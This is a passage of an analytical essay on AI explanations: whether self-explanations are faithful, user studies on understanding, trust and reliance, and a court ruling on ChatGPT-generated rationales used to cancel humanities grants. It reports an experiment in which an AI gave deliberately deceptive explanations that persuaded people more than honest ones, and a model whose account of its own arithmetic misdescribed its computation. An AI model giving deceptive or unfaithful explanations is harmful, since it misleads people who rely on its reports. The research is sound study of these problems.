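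The first objection applies to the prediction tests too, and Mayne and colleagues measured its effect. An observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%, because the model sometimes answers differently. The gain from its explanations was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%. Using real patients instead of texts with words removed also avoids the strangest inputs.

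Randomness is even less likely to explain the poor results in the study of matching records, because Teofili and colleagues used the least random setting, repeated everything five times and found little variation. The calculated explanations also passed the tests that the self-explanations did badly on. The third objection partly supports the other side, as Herrewijnen and colleagues recognise. If a model attributes its verdict to certain words but gives the same verdict without them, the natural conclusion is that the explanation was wrong.

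They propose judging an explanation by whether it helps people decide and act, as well as by whether it is faithful. They keep faithfulness as a criterion because they think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Right predictions from the wrong account

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well and still misdescribe how the model works. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the one, but researchers found two parallel paths inside the model and no such step. Someone who believed the explanation would still usually predict the model's answers to similar sums, because carrying the one gives the right answer and the model usually does too. An accurate description of the two paths would hardly improve those predictions.

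The same thing can happen with a loan. A bank might offer only one, repaid at 300 euros a month. Its model refuses anyone for whom the instalment is more than a quarter of monthly income, but the bank's letters give the minimum income as 1,200 euros. A quarter of 1,200 is 300, so the letter predicts every decision and would get a normalised gain of 100%. If the bank then introduces a smaller loan at 200 euros a month, an applicant who earns 1,000 euros would get it, because the instalment is only a fifth of his income, but he won't apply if he believes the letter.

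More varied test cases would have exposed the difference, and such cases are the best protection for anyone who can't look inside the model. But no set of cases covers everything a bank might do later. Until the bank introduced the second loan, the letter gave applicants all the information they needed to reapply. It would never have satisfied a court that wanted the procedure "actually applied", because the model had no minimum income.

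## What readers take from each kind of explanation

The predictors in those tests were language models, and they had only one use for an explanation. People want more from one. Suppose a bank employee sees a model's verdict on a loan applicant with an explanation attached. Researchers who want to know what the explanation did for her can look at four different outcomes:

1. *Feeling that she understands.* They ask how far she agrees with a statement such as "I understand how the model works."
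2. *Predicting the model.* They show her another applicant and ask what the model will decide.
3. *Trusting it.* They ask her to rate her trust, or count how often she prefers the model's verdict to her own.
4. *Relying on it only when it is right.* They compare how often she follows its correct verdicts with how often she follows its mistakes.

Being able to predict a model does not always go with trusting it. A reader might predict a crude model perfectly and ignore it for that reason, or trust a good one without knowing what it will do next, as most people trust a weather forecast.

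### Reasons with nothing in them

An explanation can influence people without giving them any information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had an experimenter ask people who were about to use a photocopier if he or she could go first. The request was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table gives the share of people who agreed.

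| Reason given | Small request | Large request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Having to make copies is no reason to go first, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. It still worked as well as a real reason when the favour cost little. When the favour cost more, it did nothing, and only the real reason helped. People who retell the study often leave out the right-hand column, which suggests that people do check a reason when they have something to lose. (The groups were small. The jump from 60% to 93% amounts to about five people.)

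In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues tested whether people trust software as much when its explanations are empty as when they are real. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food with a real explanation, an empty one or none. Those given the empty explanation reported about as much trust as those given the real one. With only about ten people in each group, the study could have missed a fair-sized difference, and the researchers claimed only that empty explanations "may" produce similar trust.

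Both studies are a reason for caution in reading later ones. If people trust a program more with an explanation than without, they may be responding to what the explanation says or merely to being given one. Experimenters can separate the two effects by giving another group an empty explanation, but most only compare an explanation with none.

### Pricing houses with an AI's help

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared three kinds of technical explanation with no explanation at all. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of a model trained on Dutch housing data. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. For a house that the model values at 400,000 euros, the three might look like this (the figures are invented):

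- *Feature importance:* the large living area added 40,000 and the age of the building took off 15,000.
- *Single counterfactual:* with a living area of 92 square metres instead of 115, the model would have predicted 350,000.
- *Interval counterfactual:* with a living area anywhere between 85 and 95 square metres, the model would have predicted 350,000 or less.

In the first 20 rounds, participants saw a house, the model's prediction and their explanation, and estimated the true price. In the next 20, they saw only the house, and estimated both the true price and what the model would predict. In the last 30, they chose whether to price the house themselves or leave it to the model. Bad estimates lowered their score, and a higher score gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

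The table compares each kind of explanation with no explanation. The first row shows the change in the size of people's errors, roughly in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Feature importance | Single counterfactual | Interval counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the price, with the model's prediction in view | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.16 (significant) |
| Error in predicting the model | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
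| Choosing the model over oneself | No significant difference | No significant difference | More often (significant) |

In Röber and colleagues' study, only intervals did better than no explanation. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and −0.12 is close to −0.16. These results do not fully support the study's conclusion that intervals improve both understanding and trust and are clearly superior to the other explanations.

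The claim about understanding rests on the first row, which measures how close participants' estimates came to the true price. A participant who copies the model's prediction of 400,000 when the true price is 410,000 makes a small error without understanding the model. Intervals may have helped only by making people stick closer to the prediction. The second row does test understanding, and no group did better there than the people who had received no explanation in the first task. They had watched the model price 20 houses, and may have learned about as much from that as the others learned from the explanations.

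Intervals had a large effect on trust. The coefficient of 3.99 is on a logarithmic scale and means that intervals multiplied the odds of choosing the model by about 54, which is different from people choosing it 54 times as often. The calculation allows for each person's own inclination to use the model. When some people nearly always choose it and others hardly ever do, the resulting figure can be much bigger than the difference between the groups' averages. The effect disappeared in the rounds where the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house, and most people then chose the model whatever explanation they had seen.

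The extra trust probably helped participants' scores, since they tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the model's quality was the same throughout, so the experiment can't show whether people who saw intervals would also have trusted a bad model.

Earlier research on single counterfactuals shows a similar gap between what people report and what they can do. According to Röber and colleagues, people fairly consistently say that these explanations are useful and satisfying. Some studies that test whether people understand the model better find an improvement, and others don't. Only 7% of papers that propose a method for generating these explanations test it on users.

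### Seeing the whole model

A company could show people the model itself instead of an explanation, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how much this helps in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). People estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that considered either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see how the model weighed each fact, and others saw only its prediction.

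People who could see the workings of a model that used two facts were better at predicting what it would predict for another apartment. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, such as one about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual.

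So people can learn to predict a model without getting any better at knowing when to ignore it. This gives us reason to doubt that a loan officer with a readable model on her screen will catch its errors, though it is only weak evidence against Rudin's main argument, which is that a lender can give accurate reasons if its model is readable.

### Two hundred words beside a chart

People rate narrative text favorably when researchers ask how they feel about it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven technical charts, including a SHAP chart of a patient's risk of dying and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. Everyone saw each chart on its own and with an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, they rated two statements on a five-point scale, one about understanding how the model behind the chart works and one about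 trusting its prediction.

With the text, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Only 75 participants passed all three attention checks, but their results were similar. Results were also similar for an earlier group of 63 people who read explanations by the older GPT-4o.

Both outcomes are self-reports, each based on a single statement, and nobody tested whether participants had understood the charts. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text might have given people only an illusion of understanding. Their data on reading times add to this concern. The text about the circuit board is around 200 words long, yet people spent only about 5% longer on pages with text than on pages without, a difference that could be due to chance. They must have skimmed the text or spent less time on the chart.

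The text also contained information that the charts did not. The circuit-board explanation ends with the claim that such heat maps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. The researchers had instructed the language model to include accuracy improvements where it could, and to support the idea of people and AI working together. A reader who trusts the prediction more after reading this explanation may be responding to its promotional content rather than to a clearer account of the chart.

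In the statistical analysis, nearly all of the rise in trust went together with the rise in perceived understanding. Feeling that they understood more may have led people to trust more, but each person gave both ratings about the same page, so a generally good impression of the page would have raised both.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports much larger differences in trust between kinds of explanation in a simulated loan office. However, it had only 15 participants across four conditions, too few to learn much from.

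### Longer explanations and more confidence

Trust is only a good thing if the system deserves it, so it helps to compare people's confidence with how often the system is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with 301 people and three language models. For the multiple-choice questions, the procedure was:

1. The model answers a question, and the researchers record the probability it assigned to its answer internally.
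2. They prompt the model again to explain the answer it chose.
3. A participant reads the question and the explanation, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence.

Participants overestimated how often the models were right, and their judgments separated correct answers from incorrect ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This tendency is unhelpful for someone reading a refusal letter, because models can easily produce more text, and in the hint experiments the longer chains of thought tended to be the ones that left out the hint.

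Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded. People's estimates improved on both counts when the opening words matched the model's internal probability, so that low-probability answers began by expressing doubt. The models in this study are old, but the remedy doesn't depend on the model. It states in ordinary words how probable the model made its answer, which is an accurate fact about the computation that a reader can use.

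### Following the computer when it is wrong

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use narrative text when making their own decisions. The 320 participants read short profiles and judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o had made a prediction for each profile, with an accuracy of about 67% to 76%. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw GPT-4o's explanation of it, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive version. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

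The explanations did not significantly change how often participants were right, but those who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. The increase with persuasive explanations was not quite significant, and extreme explanations had an even smaller effect, perhaps because readers found them overdone.

It may seem odd that people could follow a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. With only two possible answers, a person's accuracy depends on three things:

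accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Here a is the share of the AI's predictions that are right, r is how often the person follows it when it is right, and w is how often she follows it when it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time (the other figures are invented as well):

| | Follows correct predictions | Follows wrong predictions | Follows the AI overall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
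| Prediction alone | 85% | 60% | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| With explanation | 88% | 67% | 81.7% | 71.5% |

The explanation makes this person more willing to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong, so her small gain when it is right is cancelled by an equal loss when it is wrong. Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern when they analysed the AI's correct and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the predictions were fairly good at rejecting the wrong ones. With explanations, people followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for correct ones.

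The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. If both rates had risen by 5 percentage points, accuracy in the example would have gone up by 2 points, which the researchers could easily have missed with 80 people in each condition. The explanations may therefore have done some good, but the experiment does show that higher reliance is a poor sign of better decisions.

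Nobody checked whether GPT-4o's explanations were faithful, but even a faithful explanation might not have helped participants spot a wrong prediction. An explanation that cites a student's good health and supportive family makes a predicted pass sound plausible, even when the student goes on to fail.

### Good arguments for the wrong answer

An explanation written to support a falsehood can do more harm. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 Americans to rate how likely news headlines or trivia statements were to be true. An AI then labelled each one true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Half of the participants also received an explanation of the AI's verdict. About half the time the AI was deceptive, meaning that it gave the wrong verdict and any explanation supported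 that verdict.

The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than the honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did. Neither doing well on a test of careful thinking nor trusting the AI less reliably protected people.

Deceptive explanations could have changed beliefs more than honest ones partly because readers' beliefs had further to shift. Someone who already doubts a false headline can't become much more doubtful when the AI agrees with her, but her belief can change a lot when it disagrees. This doesn't account for the advantage over wrong verdicts given without explanations, where beliefs could shift equally far. The researchers also used software to select the best of several explanations that GPT-3 wrote for each statement, then checked the selections by hand, so the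 experiment tested only its most polished deceptive explanations.

Danry and colleagues found that people considered explanations less credible when they wouldn't support the verdict even if true. One such explanation cited a television network's hiring of a politician's former campaign manager as support for a headline about the network's plans to expand. The network could have hired that person without this showing anything about an expansion. Like the people faced with a large request at the photocopier, these readers paid some attention to content.

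These explanations support a claim about the world, which a reader could in principle look up. A refused applicant who reads that his employment counted against him is worse off, because he can't look up in any public source how the bank's model treated his job.

### The same content in words and in charts

Testing whether narrative text works better than a technical format requires giving people the same content in both. A few studies come close to this. *LLMs for XAI* (2024) reports a pilot study that compared its best-rated narratives with bar graphs of the same explanations. Twelve people preferred the narratives overall, and four preferred the graphs. Eleven found the narratives easier to understand, and five found the graphs easier. The questions were about preference and ease, so the results are further evidence of how people feel about explanations.

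In the credit test by Martens and colleagues, which measured comprehension, people did better with stories than with SHAP plots. But each of the eight questions was about a different loan case, so the stories' advantage may have come partly from easier cases. Swapping the cases between stories and plots for half of the participants would have shown whether it did.

For a fourth question, participants decided on the loan themselves. With either format, 44% made the same decision as the model. Better understanding of the reasons for the model's decision did not make people more likely to agree with it, which is appropriate if they had their own view of the applicant.

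Röber and colleagues randomly assigned each participant an explanation in sentences, a table or a picture, which allowed a fair comparison of the formats. However, they varied the format mainly to confirm that the advantage of intervals did not depend on it. With 236 people split across twelve combinations of explanation and format, each group had only about 20 people, too few to show anything but a very large difference between sentences and tables.

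The two studies set different tasks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether explanations help people predict a model. Participants in the credit test had the story or plot in front of them when they judged how changing two factors would affect the decision. In the second housing task, people had to predict the model's price for a new house from what they remembered of earlier ones. Reading an answer off a page is easier than learning how a model behaves. A refused applicant can keep the letter and consult it, so he mostly needs to be able to read the answer from it, while a loan officer who works with the model every day needs to learn how it behaves.

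### Data scientists and the general public

Martens and colleagues also surveyed 66 members of the public and 36 data scientists about the stories. The data scientists answered twice, once for their own use and once for a general audience. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement.

| Statement about the stories | Public | Data scientists, own use | Data scientists, for the public |
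|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to interpret | 92% | 61% | 92% |
| More confident of understanding | 80% | 39% | 92% |
| Faster to understand | 88% | 44% | 89% |
| Likely to use | 92% | 61% | 83% |

Most data scientists did not feel a story improved their own understanding, but nearly all expected it to improve other people's. They may be right, given how badly the public did with SHAP plots in the comprehension test. The figures for the public are harder to interpret, because these people had seen only the stories and could not know whether they would have been less confident without them. In the later comprehension test, where people used both formats, about 79% still preferred stories for ease and for confidence.

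Six data scientists saw little value in the stories because the plot and the table already contained the information. Another said in the stories' favour that checking one against the numbers is easier than writing one from scratch. Such a check helps show whether a story is faithful, but only readers who have the numbers can do it, and members of the public usually don't have them.

Truss and colleagues likewise found that people who used explanation tools less often gained more from the added text. Frequent users gave higher ratings to begin with, which left less room for improvement on a five-point scale. It is also doubtful how many of them were experts, because 59% of this sample from a general survey website claimed to use such tools at least weekly, and some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

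Experts can also trust an explanation too much. Truss and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ehsan and others in which people with and without a background in AI both placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. Numbers, like fluent prose, can look convincing even when the explanation doesn't merit trust.

### When an explanation helps people decide

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations improve people's decisions, partly because they use different comparison groups. In 2022 Schemmer and colleagues pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that people did better with an AI and its explanations than with no AI, but no better than with the AI's predictions alone. A company could cite the first comparison as evidence that explanations work, even though the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

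Much of the remaining difference seems to depend on the task. The inspectors whose accuracy rose to 96.3% had a heat map that marked a spot on a circuit board, where they could see whether a part was missing. In an experiment at a public art festival, explanations improved visitors' decisions about picking mushrooms, which Marusich and colleagues mention as an exception to the usual result. Those visitors may also have been able to compare what the explanation pointed to with the mushroom itself.

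Someone judging whether a student will pass can't do anything similar. The explanation repeats facts from the profile she has already read and uses them to argue for the verdict, so she has nothing further to look at. Most decisions about people are like this. A lender won't know for years whether an applicant will repay, and if it refuses the loan it will never know. In such cases, an explanation is unlikely to reveal a wrong prediction, but it could still reveal a wrong input, such as a default by someone else with the same name.

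### People who have been refused something

Across these experiments, text explanations reliably make people feel that they understand a system, and often make them trust or follow it more. The evidence that people actually understand it better is weaker. It is strongest when they have an accurate text in front of them and a question that the text can answer. None of these studies showed that narrative text helps people rely on a system only when it is right.

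Unlike a refused applicant, the participants had also lost nothing because of the decisions they read about. They priced houses they were not buying, predicted the grades of students they had never met, or played the part of a bank employee. A real applicant might read his letter much more carefully than someone earning a few dollars for a survey, just as people considered the large request at the photocopier more carefully than the small one. But he might also dismiss a true explanation because he is angry, or accept a false one because he already feared his income was too low.

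A refused applicant also needs different things from an explanation. The bank has already followed the model's advice, so whether he would follow it doesn't matter. A useful test would randomly assign refused applicants to receive a list of factors, a counterfactual or a narrative, all computed from the same decision. The researchers could then ask each applicant what he would have to change to be approved, test his answer by making that change in the model's input, and later record who corrected an error, appealed or reapplied successfully.

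Such a test should also record which readers take no action. CK went to court partly because the phrase "equal weighting" didn't help her understand why she had been refused a phone contract. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a fluent letter about her finances, she might have felt that she understood the refusal and taken no action.

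## Cancelled grants: a chatbot's rationales adopted by a government

In early April 2025, scholars, writers and institutions across the United States received a form letter cancelling grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded them. The letters ended more than 1,400 grants, together worth over 100 million dollars. Some recipients sued, and the documents they obtained through the court contained a second set of reasons, written by ChatGPT, that the letter had left out.

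On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal trial court in Manhattan decided *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. The case raised the question of whether officials who use a language model's explanation have made it their own, whereas researchers who test such models ask whether the explanation matches the model's computation.

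### One question about every grant

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated how closely each grant awarded since January 2021 was connected with these subjects, as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut federal spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government or judged humanities projects. Before they first met the NEH's leaders, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

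Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. His spreadsheet has about 1,160 rows of descriptions, and neither man read the applications behind them.

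ChatGPT answered yes for all three of these projects:

- *A history of plastics in American cities.* The reason was that "the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", which affected waste management and infrastructure codes. The answer ended with "#DEI".
- *An anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.* The reason was that it explored their engagement with the Holocaust, "highlighting themes of witnessing, memory, and resilience".
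- *A pilot project to digitise flap books, which have parts that the reader lifts, from a medical library.* The reason was that it addressed a gap in current practice, "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

The first answer summarizes the project fairly and adds a label, but it doesn't connect plastics with diversity. At around 175 characters, it also exceeds the limit. In the third, "inclusivity" seems to refer to including an awkward kind of book. Only the second is about a persecuted group, which is at least a subject people discuss as part of DEI.

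McMahon thought it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred that the officials wanted grounds for cancelling grants and had supplied them. That is possible, but the wording of the question alone may explain ChatGPT's answers. As she also pointed out, almost any project in the humanities relates "at all" to somebody's history, culture or identity.

### What the grantees read

Fox added ChatGPT's answers to the lists of grants for cancellation, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". The grantees never saw this column. In one version of the letter, dated 1 April, DOGE staff told them that their grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and "materially fails to comply" with the grant's terms. They added that the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda, and that an executive order required it to drop every activity not mandated by law.

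Everyone who received that version got these same reasons. The historian of plastics could not have learned from the letter that anyone had connected his work with DEI, or why the agency was keeping its grants for the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

By the time the case reached judgment, there were three accounts of the cancellations:

| Who gave it | Who received it | Reasons |
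|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in Fox's spreadsheet | DOGE and the NEH's leaders | This project relates to DEI |
| DOGE staff, in the letter | The grantees | Agency priorities, breach of the grant's terms, the president's agenda |
| The government's lawyers | The court | Carrying out presidential orders, ending grants linked to DEI and similar subjects, reducing spending |

The claim about breaking the grant's terms is the clearest rationalisation. The officials had not found that any particular recipient had broken the terms, so this cannot have been why they cancelled the grants. The reference to the president's agenda was closer to the truth, because Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear to the agency that they were looking for any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it involved DEI.

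The letter also gave a false impression of who had decided. It carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, but DOGE staff wrote it, typed his signature and sent it from an address outside the agency. McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he told Fox by email that there was "no justification" for cancelling a project when the DEI rationale itself made clear that the project had no DEI component. He added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. When lawyers later showed him some of the rationales, he said the one about flap books "mischaracterizes the grant".

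The grantees found this out only because a judge intervened. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its full record of the decision, and none described how it had selected the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more documents, including the evidence about ChatGPT. A refused borrower who suspects that his letter is a rationalisation can rarely get a court to order such a search.

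### Blaming the chatbot

The government's lawyers argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT and not the government. They also described the chatbot's output as only context for the officials' decisions. These defences are hard to reconcile, because if the output was only context, then people, not ChatGPT, did the sorting.

McMahon held that using AI did not excuse what the officials had done, and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). She compared the attempt to blame the software to the excuse of a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson, who said that the devil made her do it, as The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports. The classifications were the government's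 own because Fox had chosen the program, written the question, left its key term undefined and put the answers into the lists.

The claim about context has slightly more factual support, because for some grants a "No" from ChatGPT may have made no difference to the outcome. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. McDonald also emailed DOGE asking it to spare projects whose own rationales showed no connection with DEI, and DOGE refused.

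Showing that ChatGPT's answers had no effect would not have helped the government. The officials' own preferences would then have decided which grants to cancel, and the plaintiffs objected to those preferences in the first place. The court found that DOGE had selected grants partly because the previous administration had awarded them, a criterion that did not involve ChatGPT.

Many of the classifications were wrong, but this did not help the government. McMahon relied on *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which a police officer lost his position as a detective because his superiors thought he was campaigning for a mayoral candidate, when he was only picking up a yard sign for his mother. The Supreme Court held that he could sue because his claim depended on his employer's reason for punishing him, even though that reason rested on a mistake. Likewise, an official who cancels a grant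 because he thinks it promotes DEI is penalising a viewpoint, even if the funded book is about plastics.

### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds. The first was freedom of speech, and she called the cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". The government can choose its own message, but when it sets up a programme to support other people's expression, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes their views. NEH grants support independent scholars, and the agency's terms allow grantees to state that their conclusions are not the government's.

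Fox's question could be read as asking about a subject, not a viewpoint, since a book attacking diversity programmes would also relate to DEI and ChatGPT should have flagged it too. She answered that DEI is itself a viewpoint, namely that it is wrong to exclude historically disadvantaged groups, and that the question's only purpose was to find work expressing it. That purpose is easier to establish from the presidential orders and the officials' testimony than from the wording of the question.

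The second ground was equal protection. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the court held that the officials had used explicit classifications by race, sex, religion, national origin and other characteristics that were not rationally related to any legitimate government interest.

The third was that DOGE had no legal power to end the grants. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, acting within set procedures. It had also told the agency to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, so DOGE was objecting to grants for something the law listed as a purpose. McDonald's name on the letters did not change this conclusion, and McMahon called it a "fig leaf" over a decision that other people had made.

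She did not rule on whether ChatGPT's explanations were faithful. It was enough for her three grounds that officials had asked for the answers and used them, whatever happened inside the model when it connected plastics with DEI.

The court permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations and ordered it to withdraw the letters, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The appeal could be decided on which court should hear the case, an issue that has little to do with reasons. In 2025 the Supreme Court suggested in emergency orders that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. McMahon held that this did not apply to claims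 that the government violated the Constitution or lacked legal power, but a higher court may disagree.

### Reasons that come too late

The grantees also claimed that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. McMahon did not decide that claim, because winning it would have brought them nothing more and she might not have had jurisdiction over it. In cases under that law, courts apply a stricter rule about after-the-fact reasons than any that private lenders face when they explain a refusal. The rule comes from two Supreme Court decisions about a water company.

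While the Federal Water Service Corporation was reorganising under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), its managers, including members of the Chenery family, bought preferred shares that the reorganisation would convert into a stake in the new company. The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers convert those shares on the same terms as other investors. Its stated reason was that courts had long held company managers to a duty that ruled out such purchases.

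In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the earlier court decisions did not establish any such duty. The SEC's lawyers offered a better argument, based on the agency's experience of how managers can abuse a reorganisation. The court refused to uphold the order on that basis because the SEC had not relied on it when making the decision. It held that a court must judge an agency's order by the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". The SEC reconsidered the case, reached the same result, and gave its experience as the reason. In the second *Chenery* decision (1947), the court upheld the new order.

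The rule can exclude the lawyers' reason even when that reason is true and strong. The 1947 decision shows that it was good enough. In the terms used for the loan officer, it was a normative reason for the order, but the agency could not rely on it in 1943 because it had not yet based its decision on that reason.

### The citizenship question

*Chenery* prevents an agency from replacing its stated reason with a better one, but it does not by itself deal with an agency that states a false reason when it makes a decision and sticks to it. The Supreme Court faced that problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

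Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Documents from the lawsuit showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had gone from one department to another looking for one that would request it.

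The court accepted that the law allowed Ross to ask about citizenship and that he could reasonably have chosen to, but it sent his decision back because the reason he had given "seems to have been contrived". The ruling rested on Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for it. Enforcing the Voting Rights Act would have been an adequate reason for the question, but it did not explain why Ross decided to add it. The administration dropped the question soon afterwards.

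Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the court had never before struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that opponents of any policy would now look for hidden motives. The majority tried to limit that risk. Courts may not reject a stated reason merely because officials also had unstated ones, and they normally look behind the official record only after a strong showing of bad faith. Those limits seem sensible, since most political decisions have several motives.

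McMahon cited the census case when she explained why the government's 27 documents were not enough. Without the materials that had informed the decision, she could not tell whether the stated justifications matched it.

### Whether the rule is too strict

The main argument for *Chenery* is that Congress gave the decision to the agency. If a lawyer or a judge supplies the missing reason, the agency has never made the judgment the law required of it, and someone without that authority has made it instead.

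Chief Justice John Roberts added practical arguments in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The department had ended a programme that protected from deportation people brought to the country as children. Nine months later a new secretary offered further reasons, which the court declined to consider. Roberts argued that people can respond properly to a decision only if they know its grounds at the time. He also argued that giving reasons at the time makes the public more confident that they are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit, and saves courts from having to review reasons that keep changing.

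Critics reply that the rule can waste years. The SEC took four years to reach the result it had started with. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969), four justices would not send a case back to the agency when they had no doubt about what it would do, and warned against turning judicial review into "a ping-pong game". Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in the 2020 case, thought the rule should apply to lawyers defending an agency in court but not to the official in charge of the agency, who has the authority to give new reasons.

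The critics are right when the outcome is certain and the mistake is small. They are less convincing when the agency has discretion, as it usually does, because an official who has to start again may change her mind. The court left the Commerce Department free to try again, but in the end the department did not ask about citizenship.

Language models may now make the rule too easy to satisfy. It requires a reason to exist when the agency acts. Writing a separate reason for each of 1,400 grants used to take a large staff many weeks, but Fox got more than a thousand from ChatGPT by repeating one question. If DOGE had pasted them into the letters, each grantee would have received an individual reason dated before the cancellation, and the government would not have needed to invent one later. A reason that an official obtains beforehand to support a result he already wants is still a rationalisation,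 but no one can tell that from its date.

### Making a generated text one's own

Suppose an official at the NEH, with full authority to end a grant, asks a chatbot whether anything is wrong with it. The chatbot replies that the budget counts one salary twice. She checks the budget, finds that it does, and cancels the grant because of the error. The error is now the agency's reason, whether or not the chatbot's sentence describes the calculations that produced it. If a colleague had pointed out the error instead, it wouldn't matter how the colleague had noticed it. If the grantee objects, the grantee and the official can look at the budget together.

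An institution can therefore adopt a machine-written text as its stated reason if the people with power to decide rely on the text when they decide. The institution then has to answer for that reason. The agency can't send the grantee to the company that made the chatbot, or excuse a bad reason by pointing out that no human wrote it.

Adopting a reason doesn't make it a good one. If the official had misread the budget, the agency would be responsible for a false reason. The chatbot's answer about plastics was still absurd after it became the government's classification through DOGE's use of it.

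Now suppose the official reads only the word "Yes" and cancels the grant. The agency is just as responsible, but the sentence after "Yes" didn't influence her. The outcome depended on whatever produced the "Yes", and the chatbot's explanation may leave that out, as language models' explanations often do. Faithfulness matters again because the grantee can no longer find out why he lost his money by checking the stated reason against his budget. To find out, someone would have to resubmit his description with details changed and see when the answer became "No".

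Fox's procedure was probably closer to this second case. An official who had read the sentence about plastics carefully would have noticed that it did not support its label. The agency's chairman objected to some of the rationales, but the people making the decisions ignored him.

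## The proposal to judge machines by the standard applied to people

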